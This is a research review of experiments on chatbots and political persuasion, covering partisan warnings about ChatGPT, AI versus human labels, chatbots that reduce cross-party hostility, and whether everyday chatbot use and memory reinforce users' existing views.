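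Deep canvassing had a further disadvantage in the British study because a chatbot that starts by listening has fewer of its ten turns left to make a case. The study also compared instructions by measuring opinions immediately afterwards, whereas human canvassers became known for reducing prejudice over several months. The small but lasting effect in the study by Costello and colleagues suggests that a model can do some of this when researchers design the conversation around it.

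A fairer test of reframing would give opponents the same facts in two versions, one that appeals to their own values and one that appeals to the other side's. People from the target audience would first check that each version expressed the intended value. The model shouldn't do this check, because *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that language models overestimated how well their edits worked, although the edits did make partisans more receptive to news from the other side. If the reframed version passed the check and still did no better, the method would more likely be at fault than the model.

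## Do people still listen once they think the AI favours the other party?

People still move toward a chatbot's arguments after reading that it favours the other party, but less than they otherwise would. In the best test so far, such a warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. The chatbots in most persuasion experiments had no party label, which may partly explain why they could move opponents. A Democrat might suspect a Republican neighbour's motives for criticising rent control, but treat the same criticism from ChatGPT as neutral information. If so, chatbots could lose some of their advantage as people come to associate them with a party.

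### How a source cue works

A source cue is information about who is speaking. People tend to be more open to new information when the source seems knowledgeable and has no personal interest in the matter, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind*. A cue can therefore change how persuasive a listener finds an argument, even if the words stay the same.

Under Bayes' rule, a claim is weaker evidence if the listener thinks the speaker would probably make it even if it were false. Suppose a renter thinks there is a 20% chance that rent control reduces the supply of housing, and a chatbot tells her that it does. If she considers the chatbot neutral, she might expect it to say this 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. The statement is three times as likely if the claim is true, so her estimate rises to 43%. If she thinks the chatbot favours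 a party that opposes rent control, she might still expect it to say this 90% of the time if the claim is true, but 60% of the time if it is false. The statement is then only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, so her estimate rises to 27%.

A source cue can also provoke motivated reasoning. Someone who feels her party is under attack may look for counterarguments she wouldn't otherwise have sought.

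There is some evidence that people see AI as relatively neutral. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, ran four experiments in which 2,116 people read messages opposing their views on universal health care, vaccination or gun control. Some read that the message came from an AI model, and others that the same message came from a human. On health care, participants rated ChatGPT as less biased than a human expert (4.21 versus 5.06) and less intent on persuading them (5.26 versus 6.54).

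Participants also said they were more receptive to the message about vaccination or gun control when they thought an AI had written it. But the human sources in those experiments were a social media influencer and an advocacy group, which people may expect to push a view. People can also feel receptive to a message without changing their minds, and the researchers call their evidence of attitude change preliminary.

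### A warning about ChatGPT's politics

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested the effect of perceived bias directly, by changing what people read about ChatGPT before they talked with it. In December 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed 2,144 Americans who held at least one of these beliefs:

- the federal government should balance its budget as a household does
- rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing
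- each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen
- trade deficits are bad because they close factories and cost jobs
- tax cuts pay for themselves
- buying American-made products makes the country wealthier

The researchers chose topics that wouldn't all suit one party. Each participant discussed one belief with GPT-4.1 over three rounds of messages. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

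Before the conversation, a random quarter of participants read nothing. Another quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a party. A third group read a "light" warning that ChatGPT had been trained on material that leaned toward the party they opposed. The last group read a "heavy" warning that added facts about Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each side also saw a photo of him with a leading politician from the other party.

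| What participants read first | Average change in agreement with the mistaken belief (0 to 4 scale) | Reduction in the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.20 | |
| General warning about bias | −1.17 | 2% (not significant) |
| Light warning about the other party | −0.93 | 23% |
| Heavy warning about the other party | −0.86 | 28% |

The general warning made almost no difference, so the mention of the other party seems to have mattered more than the mention of bias. The facts about Altman added little to the light warning, and that small difference could be due to chance. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports a partly similar result, in which a warning reduced people's trust in AI-generated information in general, but a misleading article influenced their reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

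The heavy warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34.4% to 22.1%. These percentages cover only people who strongly agreed with the mistaken belief at the start, according to the published version of the study, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026). An earlier draft described them as covering everyone who agreed at least moderately, so the 34% cited above applies to a narrower group.

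The 28% figure may understate the warning's effect, because these before-to-after changes probably include some drift that ChatGPT didn't cause. If drift accounted for 0.3 points in every group, the warning would have reduced ChatGPT's own effect by 38%, from 0.90 points to 0.56, still leaving most of it intact.

Participants wrote more after the heavy warning, and another AI model that compared pairs of transcripts judged them more argumentative. The researchers found little evidence that they became more dismissive. This fits motivated reasoning better than the idea that people quietly discounted a source they doubted, although they may also have argued more because they were less persuaded.

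The warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the mistaken belief matched the usual position of the participant's party. Their effect did not differ significantly between strong and weak partisans, or between people who were especially hostile to the other party and those who were less so. The reduction was somewhat larger among Democrats than Republicans, but the study was too small to compare the parties reliably.

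This result seems to conflict with the experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, in which a party leader's disagreement didn't make arguments less effective. This may be because a warning about the speaker makes the speaker's own evidence less credible, while a leader's disagreement doesn't. DiGiuseppe and Robison also point to an experiment by Jin Woo Kim (2025) on the Affordable Care Act. Information moved people by 6 percentage points in ordinary conditions, but by only 3 when it was uncivil and the researcher had first reinforced people's party loyalty.

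### Labelling a message as AI-written

Telling people only that a message comes from an AI has less consistent effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support was 0.11 points higher on a 100-point scale with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), and results were similar across parties. But the researchers deliberately chose policies that weren't highly polarized, so participants had little reason to suspect a partisan motive.

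*Artificial Influence* describes a similar test in which 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief talked with ChatGPT. Some thought they were talking with a human expert or another participant. ChatGPT did not reduce people's certainty significantly more under its own name than when they thought it was another participant, but the expert label did make it more persuasive. How objective people considered AI made no detectable difference.

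In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that the same chatbot reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when people thought it was human. Their confidence in the theory fell by 13.8 points relative to a comparison group, compared with 7.9 points when people knew they were talking with an AI. Participants rated the supposed person as more neutral than the AI, the opposite of what Lu and colleagues found. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking with a human, which could have left an unusually trusting group, although those excluded had similar initial beliefs to those who remained.

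Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no meaningful difference between the labels in conversations about conspiracy theories more generally. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the results differ because health is more personal, or because people have become warier of chatbots since the earlier study. If people have become warier, they may be starting to see AI as less neutral even without a party label.

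Salvi and colleagues found that people who thought their debate opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving toward its position, but being persuaded may have influenced their guess. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 1,523 Americans how neutral they thought language models were, then had them discuss policies with one. People who thought the models were neutral were not consistently easier to persuade.

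Aldahoul and colleagues found that people moved about 6 percentage points less when a model argued against their party. They caution that this result needs replication because it contradicted both their prediction and their pilot study. The same pattern appeared when the models had no instructions to take a side, even though those conversations had no detectable persuasive effect overall, so it may reflect something other than resistance to partisan arguments.

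These experiments suggest that being machines is not the main reason chatbots persuade people. The experiments are a weaker test of whether seeming nonpartisan helps, because the supposed humans usually had no party label either.

### Giving the speaker a party

In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) asked about 3,300 people in the US and Britain to state their position on an issue that mattered to them, and a language model wrote a counterargument. The researchers randomly varied whether the counterargument appeared to come from a supporter of the participant's party, a supporter of the other party, or someone with no stated party.

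The party label had no significant effect on participants' positions. But an out-party label provoked more partisan attacks, and either party's label made respectful, well-reasoned replies 4 to 5 percentage points less common than with no label. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues had a chatbot speak as a Democrat or a Republican, participants' positions didn't detectably change.

These results don't show that a persuasive chatbot could be given a party label without losing influence. Both experiments only compared versions of a conversation or argument with each other, so they can't show how much any version persuaded people. Participants also chose issues they cared about, so they may have been hard to persuade. If none of the arguments was persuasive, there was no persuasive effect for a party label to reduce. A better test would randomly add a party label to a chatbot known to persuade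 opponents, and include a comparison group that hears no argument.

### AI companies are acquiring party reputations

The warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment resembled claims that Americans already hear from politicians and campaigners. In July 2025, President Trump issued an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". In December, according to a Reuters report that DiGiuseppe and Robison cite, the government planned to require its AI suppliers to measure their systems' political bias. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, has blamed "woke" training data for left-wing bias. On the left, growing campaign donations from AI companies and their executives helped inspire QuitGPT, which urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

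Opinions of some AI companies have also become more partisan. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024, but 12 points higher by May 2026, according to Axios (2026). The gap for Anthropic, which makes Claude, was only 1 point, even though the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Harris Poll (2026), which conducted the survey, attributes much of Democrats' scepticism about AI companies to job losses, economic disruption and the concentration of technological power.

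OpenAI's reputation matters more than most other AI companies' because so many people use ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) shows that in February 2026, 44% of American adults said they ever used ChatGPT, compared with 8% for xAI's Grok and 6% for Claude.

However, people can dislike a company without thinking its chatbot favours the other party. Among participants who read no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, even though Republicans rate OpenAI more highly. A Democrat might distrust OpenAI because of job losses but still trust what ChatGPT tells her about rent control.

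Declining trust isn't always partisan. Seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust in the US over a year, according to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026*. Neither party has a clear advantage on AI as an issue. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, 23% of Americans trusted Democrats to handle it and 25% trusted Republicans.

### How much persuasion could chatbots lose?

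A reputation for favouring one party will probably make a chatbot less persuasive to the other party's supporters, but it is unlikely to eliminate the effect. If a reputation reduced persuasion as much as the heavy warning did, the 15.2-point shift among people who initially disagreed in the largest British study would shrink to about 11 points. The US election chatbots openly argued for Harris or Trump and still appear to have moved some opponents, so people don't have to think a chatbot is impartial to be persuaded by it.

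A chatbot's real reputation could matter more or less than a warning in an experiment. Participants read the warning just before the conversation, when it was hard to ignore. In ordinary life, people may not think about Altman's donations when they ask ChatGPT a question. But they may hear for years, from politicians they trust, that a chatbot is against them.

Chatbots might offset some of the damage by citing sources from both sides. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people moved further toward the truth after seeing AI messages whose sources had a mix of political leanings than after seeing messages whose sources all leaned the same way. The researchers analysed the messages afterwards, so other differences between them could explain the result. Active listening may also help. In experiments by Hruschka and Appel (2026)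 with 1,035 Americans, a chatbot that listened actively made people more willing to talk again with humans and AIs who held opposing opinions.

A chatbot's reputation for favouring one party could also make it more persuasive to that party's supporters. Republicans might take an argument for a higher minimum wage more seriously from a chatbot they consider conservative, much as they might from a Republican politician. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only warnings that the chatbot favoured the other party, so their results can't show whether this happens.

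Chatbots may lose more influence because people avoid them than because people resist their arguments. The heavy warning made participants 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use AI again to challenge their political and economic opinions. In the experiment, participants went straight from the warning to a conversation with ChatGPT, but outside a survey, someone who distrusts ChatGPT can close it or choose a chatbot whose politics they prefer.

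## Does talking with an AI make people less hostile to the other party?

Talking with an AI can make people feel warmer toward the other party, but most of the change fades within weeks. A good policy argument isn't enough, because hostility depends largely on what people think the other party's supporters are like, and a case for higher immigration or stricter gun laws may give them no reason to reconsider that.

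### Closer views without warmer feelings

Suppose a Democrat rates her support for stricter gun laws at 90 out of 100 and thinks the average Republican is at 10. If a chatbot persuades her to move to 80, the gap she sees between herself and Republicans falls from 80 points to 70, and she may still think they don't care about children's safety. If she instead learns that the average Republican is at 40, her own view stays at 90, but the gap she sees falls to 50 points, and she may think better of them.

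In experiments, Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-4's arguments made people's views on immigration and politics in schools more moderate. They also measured "democratic reciprocity", the willingness to see opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect. It rose significantly only among people who had a back-and-forth conversation about politics in schools. Single messages on either topic didn't raise it significantly, and neither did conversations about immigration.

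The researchers suggest that the schools conversations were an exception because GPT-4 often argued for tolerance of different views in them. It was partly arguing for respecting opponents, so the increase may have come from that argument rather than from people agreeing more.

### An opponent who agrees

Kim and colleagues found the reverse, a change in feelings without a change in views. They varied the chatbot's party separately from whether it agreed with the participant. Before the conversation, participants rated their own party at 74 on average and the other party at 27, a gap of 47.5 points. The table compares participants' warmth afterwards with that of people whose chatbot shared their party and agreed with them. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two in the row.

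| Chatbot | Warmth toward own party | Warmth toward other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow partisan who disagreed | −2.3 | about +0.8 | −3.1 |
| Opponent who agreed | −1.0 | +4.3 | −5.3 |
| Opponent who disagreed | about −0.7 | +2.3 | −3.0 |

All three conversations narrowed the gap, but the one with a fellow partisan who disagreed barely reduced hostility to the other side, if at all.

The agreeing opponent also changed what people believed about the other party. On a 100-point scale, participants had placed its supporters 55 points from their own position, and the conversation reduced that distance by 11 points. It is unclear whether their beliefs became more accurate, because a Republican who agrees with a Democrat about abortion may be unusual, and the researchers did not compare participants' beliefs with what each party's supporters actually think.

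Kim and colleagues argue that conversations reduce polarization most when they break the expected link between party and opinion. The disagreeing opponent is a problem for this theory, because it behaved as people would expect and still narrowed the gap by 3 points. Its effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. But participants answered that question after the conversation, so those who got it right may not be comparable across groups.

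The experiment also had no group that skipped the conversation, so its results can't be compared directly with having no conversation. If hearing agreement from a fellow partisan widens the gap by 2 points, then hearing disagreement from one would have narrowed it by only about 1 point compared with no conversation. The researchers chose the agreeing fellow partisan as their baseline because most political talk is with people who share our party and views, which makes the results a fair comparison with ordinary political talk.

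### Meeting a typical opponent

The chatbots in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* only had to answer questions as a typical member of the other party. Participants questioned them to learn what the other side thinks, and the researchers gave the chatbots no position to defend.

Democrats underestimated Republicans' concern for the environment so much that they thought the average Republican opposed green products, when the average Republican moderately supported them. The chatbot's answers as a Republican were also too low, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, while real Republicans averaged 3.7. But Democrats' own guesses were further off, so talking with the chatbot still made them more accurate. Participants whose accuracy improved more also tended to become warmer toward the other party.

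That part of the research compared people only with their earlier selves, but later experiments added comparison groups. In one, 679 Democrats spent ten minutes talking with a "Republican" chatbot, debating cats and dogs with another chatbot, or playing Space Invaders. Those who talked with the Republican chatbot then rated their warmth toward Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 in both other groups. The researchers had excluded people for reasons such as repeatedly switching browser tabs, which left 198 people in the Republican chatbot group and 244 and 237 in the others. If people who disliked the conversation were more likely to switch tabs, the 12-point difference is larger than the chatbot's real effect. A second experiment, with 1,104 Democrats and a five-minute conversation, adjusted for how warm people had felt at the start and found a difference of 9.8 points.

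The researchers also tested whether talking with the chatbot changed people's behavior. They had 1,069 Democrats and Republicans talk for five minutes with either an opposing-party chatbot about immigration or the cats-and-dogs chatbot. Participants then chose between a three-minute conversation with a real member of the other party and three minutes of reflecting on their own death, and had to do whichever they chose. Among those who had talked with the opposing-party chatbot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the others.

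This is better evidence than a warmth rating, because agreeing to talk with an opponent takes some effort. But the effect is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (1.04 to 1.71) only just excludes no effect. Willingness to talk can also rise without any increase in liking, since someone who has just practised discussing immigration may simply feel better prepared.

In another experiment, people were much less reluctant to talk with an AI opponent than with a human one. They considered three minutes with a human opponent about as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about their own death, compared with 5.1 minutes for an AI opponent. This difference may help explain why political conversation with a chatbot can improve feelings toward the other party when the same conversation between people often doesn't. The researchers cite an experiment by Santoro and Broockman in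 which members of opposing parties became less hostile after describing their perfect day to each other, but not after discussing their political disagreements.

### Listening while disagreeing

Early research used AI to improve conversations between people. For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired up 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws for online chats in October 2022. In half of the experiment, one person in each pair got help from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model. Before some of that person's messages were sent, GPT-3 offered three rewordings: one that restated the partner's point, one that acknowledged the partner's right to a different view, and one that was more polite. People accepted two-thirds of the suggestions.

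The partners, who saw only the finished messages, benefited most. When the helped person had received at least one suggestion, the partner rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher and scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity than people in chats without AI help. In chats long enough for four suggestions, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points, but this estimate is less certain because only 44% of participants were in chats that long. The AI help had no effect on anyone's views about guns, which it was not intended to change.

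Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, later had the chatbot itself use the same techniques. They asked Americans about Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy, then had GPT-4o-mini argue against each participant's most extreme view. One version was firm and avoided phrases that signal openness. Another acknowledged the participant's view, hedged its own claims and ended each message with a question. A comparison group talked with a chatbot about firefighters.

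Across the two experiments, the firm chatbot made views less extreme by 0.28 standard deviations and the listening one by 0.27. But people who talked with the listening chatbot felt 0.23 standard deviations warmer toward someone who disagreed with them than people who had talked about firefighters, and 0.55 warmer than people who had talked with the firm chatbot. The firm chatbot therefore seems to have left people colder than a chat about firefighters did. On a second measure, which asked whether such a person was selfish, mean or open-minded, the firm chatbot did not worsen these ratings, and the listening one again did better.

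Because the researchers randomly assigned the style and had both chatbots argue against the participant, this is strong evidence that the way an AI disagrees affects people's feelings separately from their views. The evidence that the listening chatbot made people more willing to talk with human opponents is weaker, because the researchers compared it only with the firm chatbot on this measure. Some or all of the difference could come from the firm chatbot making people less willing.

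The first experiment also included a chatbot that acknowledged the participant's view but didn't ask questions. It left people feeling no warmer toward the other party than the chat about firefighters did, but much warmer than the firm chatbot did. Acknowledging people's views may keep a chatbot from making their feelings worse, but it may also need to ask questions to improve them. One experiment is weak evidence for that distinction.

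### Arguing people toward the middle

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) tried to reduce division by moderating people's views directly. In his first experiment, 811 Americans who wanted either more or less US support for Ukraine talked with GPT-4o for six minutes. In the treatment group, GPT-4o argued for keeping support at its current level, the midpoint of a seven-point scale. In the comparison group, it discussed the war while trying to make people more confident in their existing views.

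The treatment moved people 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the comparison conversation did. The gap between liberals' and conservatives' average positions fell by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58, although most people didn't change their answer. The treatment had no detectable effect on how people felt about those with very different opinions, or on whether they thought such people shared their moral values, but it did increase how well they said they could understand such people.

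A second experiment, on immigration, compared the chatbot with a written list of arguments and with human persuaders who could earn a $1 bonus. This time the chatbot did not improve understanding, but belief in shared moral values rose by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale after the conversation. Warmth also rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Since the two experiments found improvements on different measures, neither result is very convincing by itself.

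Walter also gave participants a dollar to divide between themselves and someone with the opposite view. They gave away 20 to 25 cents on average, with no significant difference between the chatbot, the text and the human persuaders. The experiment had no untreated group, so it can't show whether any of them made people more generous.

### Debate or discussion?

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people become more open-minded when they argue against their own position, as some classroom studies suggest. They had 527 Americans argue for or against their own view on an issue such as voting by mail. Most argued with GPT-5.1, which took the opposite side in either a combative debate or a cooperative discussion, while 58 wrote an essay alone.

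People who defended their own view against the AI changed more than those who played devil's advocate. Their position on the issue moved 0.20 standard deviations further toward the other side, and the gap between how they judged people who agreed with them and people who didn't narrowed by 0.21 standard deviations more. Those playing devil's advocate heard a fluent AI defend what they already believed, which may have reassured them that they were right. About 17% of them also failed to argue against their own view as asked.

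The researchers estimate that only 15% of the extra improvement in feelings from defending one's own view came from people moving closer on the issue. The estimate is only suggestive because they didn't randomly assign how much people's positions changed, but it fits the evidence from the other experiments that views and feelings can change separately.

Among people defending their own view, debate worked as well as discussion. This is surprising because Hruschka and Appel found that a firm chatbot left people colder. One difference is that even the debating AI ended by commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments, while Hruschka and Appel told their firm chatbot to avoid signs of openness throughout. This recognition may be enough to keep a hard argument from causing resentment, though nobody has tested this directly.

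### What changes views and what changes feelings

The table compares the immediate results.

| Study | What the AI did | Views on the issue | Feelings toward opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues, 2025 | Argued against participants' views | More moderate | More respect only after conversations about schools |
| Walter | Argued for the middle position | More moderate | Little consistent change |
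| Hruschka and Appel, firm chatbot | Argued without signs of openness | More moderate | Colder or unchanged |
| Hruschka and Appel, listening chatbot | Argued, acknowledged and asked questions | More moderate | Warmer |
| Zhu and colleagues | Argued with people defending their own view | More moderate | Smaller gap between allies and opponents |
| Kim and colleagues | Spoke as an opponent who agreed | No detectable change | Warmer |
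| Argyle and colleagues, 2023 | Reworded messages between people | No added change | More respect |

People's views shifted when the AI argued against them. People felt better about their opponents when they learned something unexpected about them, or when someone who disagreed treated their own opinion with respect. The listening chatbot changed both views and feelings because it combined respect with counterarguments.

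This pattern is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from comparing studies that differ in topics, models and measures. Kim and colleagues asked about the other party, while Hruschka and Appel asked about a person who disagrees on one issue. A Democrat may feel warmer toward someone who wants lower energy prices without feeling any warmer toward Republicans. A better experiment would randomly vary both whether the chatbot argues and whether it gives accurate information about the other party's supporters, then measure views and feelings in every group.

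Warmer feelings also don't guarantee more democratic attitudes. Kim and colleagues found no change in support for partisan violence or for undemocratic tactics against the other party, though support for both was already low. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, people who defended their own view against the AI were slightly less supportive of democratic norms afterward than people who defended it in an essay. That comparison was exploratory and involved few essay writers, so the difference may be due to chance.

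### Are participants just being polite?

After a pleasant conversation with a "Republican" chatbot, a participant can easily guess why a researcher asks how she feels about Republicans, and she may give a warmer answer to be helpful. Researchers call this a demand effect.

The risk is greatest when the treatment and comparison groups do very different things. People who debate cats and dogs get no hint that they should feel warmer toward Republicans, so the 12-point and 9.8-point differences may partly reflect politeness. Kim and colleagues reduced the risk by having everyone talk about politics with a partisan chatbot. Politeness could explain their results only if participants had guessed which combination of party and opinion the researchers expected to work best. Kim and colleagues still treat their immediate results as an upper limit on lasting change.

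Researchers can also hide a study's purpose. Zhu and colleagues told participants that they were collecting opinions to train an AI. Walter measured views on Ukraine again about a month later in what looked like an unrelated survey, with a different account, a new design and filler questions. The shift toward the middle had lasted, so politeness can't easily explain it. No study has provided equally strong evidence for warmer feelings toward the other party, although the choice to talk with a real opponent comes closest.

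### How long do warmer feelings last?

Kim and colleagues surveyed 82% of their participants again after at least four weeks. By then, the effect of meeting an opponent who agreed with them on the gap in warmth had shrunk from 5.3 points to 1.2 and was no longer statistically significant. The clearest lasting change was that people who had met a fellow partisan who disagreed with them still saw their own party as further from their position. In the synthetic contact research, the 9.8-point difference among Democrats fell to 1.0 point within a week, though the combined results of two of the experiments suggest that a small effect remained. The early study of AI help in conversations about guns found no remaining effect after nearly three months.

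The original changes may still have been sincere, since real feelings can fade too. After a single conversation, people return to the same news, friends and politicians that shaped their opinion of the other party, and these may undo its effect. But feelings don't necessarily fade faster. The AI deep canvassing conversations described earlier still had an effect on prejudice against undocumented immigrants after five weeks.

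Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but the evidence is sparse. Zhu and colleagues brought people back after two weeks, and the gap in how they judged allies and opponents had returned by the start of the second session. That session covered a new issue, so the researchers couldn't tell whether people still felt warmer toward opponents on the first issue.

People would also have to want to talk with the AI again. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants were most satisfied with the fellow-partisan chatbot that agreed with them, and every other version left them trusting AI less. Hruschka and Appel's results are more encouraging. Both of their chatbots argued against participants' most extreme view, but people were far more willing to talk again with the listening chatbot than with the firm one, by 1.35 standard deviations.

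## Does everyday use of chatbots reinforce the views people already hold?

Everyday chatbot use probably reinforces people's political views a little, but the size of the effect is unknown. In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the subject and told the chatbot what to argue. In everyday use, people choose which chatbot to use and what to ask it, and the chatbot may adapt its answer to what it has learned about them. Any of these can make people read more of what they already believe. Social scientists call the preference for agreeable information selective exposure, and studied it in television news long before chatbots.

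### When Fox News viewers watched CNN

In 2020, Broockman and Kalla tested what happens when people watch news they would normally avoid. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, a conservative channel, and very little CNN, which most of these viewers disliked. They then recruited 763 people who were willing to watch CNN for money. About 92% were Republicans, according to CJR (2022). The researchers paid 304 of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN instead of Fox and paid the other 459 nothing, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week for four weeks and took regular quizzes to show they had watched.

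The paid viewers learned things that Fox had barely covered. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that they became more likely to think Trump's campaign was neglecting COVID precautions at its rallies. They also became more supportive of voting by mail and less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent ballots. Their views on race, climate change and policing hardly changed. Broockman and Kalla told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that Trump's score on a feeling thermometer fell by 3 points and that they saw no effect on vote choice. The viewers moderated, with no sign of backlash, even though Trump had spent years attacking CNN's credibility.

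Aguiar (2022), in *United Facts of America*, reports that most of the paid viewers went back to Fox once the money stopped. Two months later, their opinions had returned almost completely to where they started. Watching Fox may have restored their old views, or CNN's effect may have faded, as most persuasion does. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers didn't pay anyone to keep watching CNN.

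Paying the viewers made it possible to measure the effect of watching CNN separately from the choice to watch it. CNN could change these viewers' minds, but few of them would watch it without being paid. Most chatbot experiments resemble the paid month, since they show how an opposing argument affects people who are given one, but not how often people would seek one out.

### How many people ask AI about politics?

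Estimates of how many American adults have used AI for election information range from 8%, in a Pew survey, to 40%, in one by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project, a Princeton University research group, cites both figures and attributes the range to how surveys ask the question.

Small differences in a survey's wording can greatly change how many people report using AI for political information. Someone who once asked ChatGPT when the polls close has used AI for election information, but might say no if asked whether she gets political news from chatbots. People may also forget or overlook the AI summaries that appear above search results, which 65% of Americans say they see at least sometimes. A survey that mentions these summaries will probably get a much higher figure than one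 that asks only about chatbots.

The higher estimate, 40% of adults, almost certainly uses a broad definition. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). If 40% of adults had asked one about the election, that would be four in five chatbot users. Many of them may have only looked up a date or a polling place, which gives a chatbot little opportunity to reinforce anyone's opinions.

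### People ask questions that suit their views

People can get one-sided answers from a neutral chatbot by asking one-sided questions. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people what they believed about six subjects, such as nuclear energy and crime rates, and then what they would type into Google to learn more. Depending on the subject, 9% to 34% of the search terms leaned one way. People's terms tended to lean toward their existing beliefs, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24. Few people seem to do this deliberately. In a similar study about the health effects of food and drink, only 8% said they had worded their search to confirm what they believed.

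Leung and Urminsky tested whether the wording of a query changes beliefs by randomly assigning 774 people to read ChatGPT's reply to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs about nuclear energy, crime rates and gas prices differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the replies acknowledged the opposing view.

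This is good causal evidence that a slanted question can change what someone believes, but the average effect of people's own questions is probably much smaller. On nuclear energy, 17% of the search terms were slanted. Suppose a slanted question moves a person by a quarter of a standard deviation compared with a neutral one, which is half the difference between the effects of the two opposite queries. Even if every slanted question favored the asker's existing view, the average reinforcement would be about 0.04 standard deviations per search. Repeated searches could add to this, or they could repeat information the person already has.

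Chatbots may encourage more slanted questions than search engines do. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 Americans research a controversial policy, such as student debt relief, and write a short essay about it. The researchers randomly gave each participant a web search engine or one of two AI search tools, all of which used the same balanced set of documents. With web search, the share of questions favouring the participant's own view was 1.5 percentage points higher than the share opposing it. With the AI tools, the difference was 15 to 16 points.

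Participants' attitudes didn't change significantly with any of the tools, and the essays were equally one-sided in every group. But when participants later read one new article on each side, those who had used AI search favoured the article on their own side more strongly than those who had used web search. The gap in agreement between the two articles was 1.8 to 1.9 points for AI search and 0.8 for web search. Fewer than 40 people used each AI tool, so this is only tentative evidence of polarization.

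In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues found that an AI tool slanted toward participants' own views led them to ask even more one-sided questions. This evidence is weaker because the neutral group came from the first experiment, so participants weren't randomly assigned to a neutral or slanted tool. They didn't rate the tool that favored their views as significantly more biased than the neutral one, though they noticed when a tool was slanted against them.

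Developers may be able to counter this more easily than users can. Leung and Urminsky found that prompting people to correct for their narrow searches had limited success, but search engines and chatbots that gave broader answers led people to update their beliefs more.

### ChatGPT's memory slightly changes its answers

A chatbot may answer the same question differently for different people. *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* (Lazovich, 2023) found that ChatGPT's answers to factual questions about public figures varied when it was first told the user's political affiliation. Chatbots can now also infer people's politics from earlier conversations, through a feature usually called memory.

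The Princeton group tested this in the last four days before the 2026 midterm elections. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races (Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine). A browser extension sent each question through the participant's own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration's record, local election news and how to vote. Two AI models from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), with no indication of whether memory was on.

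With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party. That is about 0.08 points on the seven-point scale, as if one answer in twelve had moved by one point and the rest had not moved. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on. The group found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so the slant seems to come mainly from what the answers emphasized.

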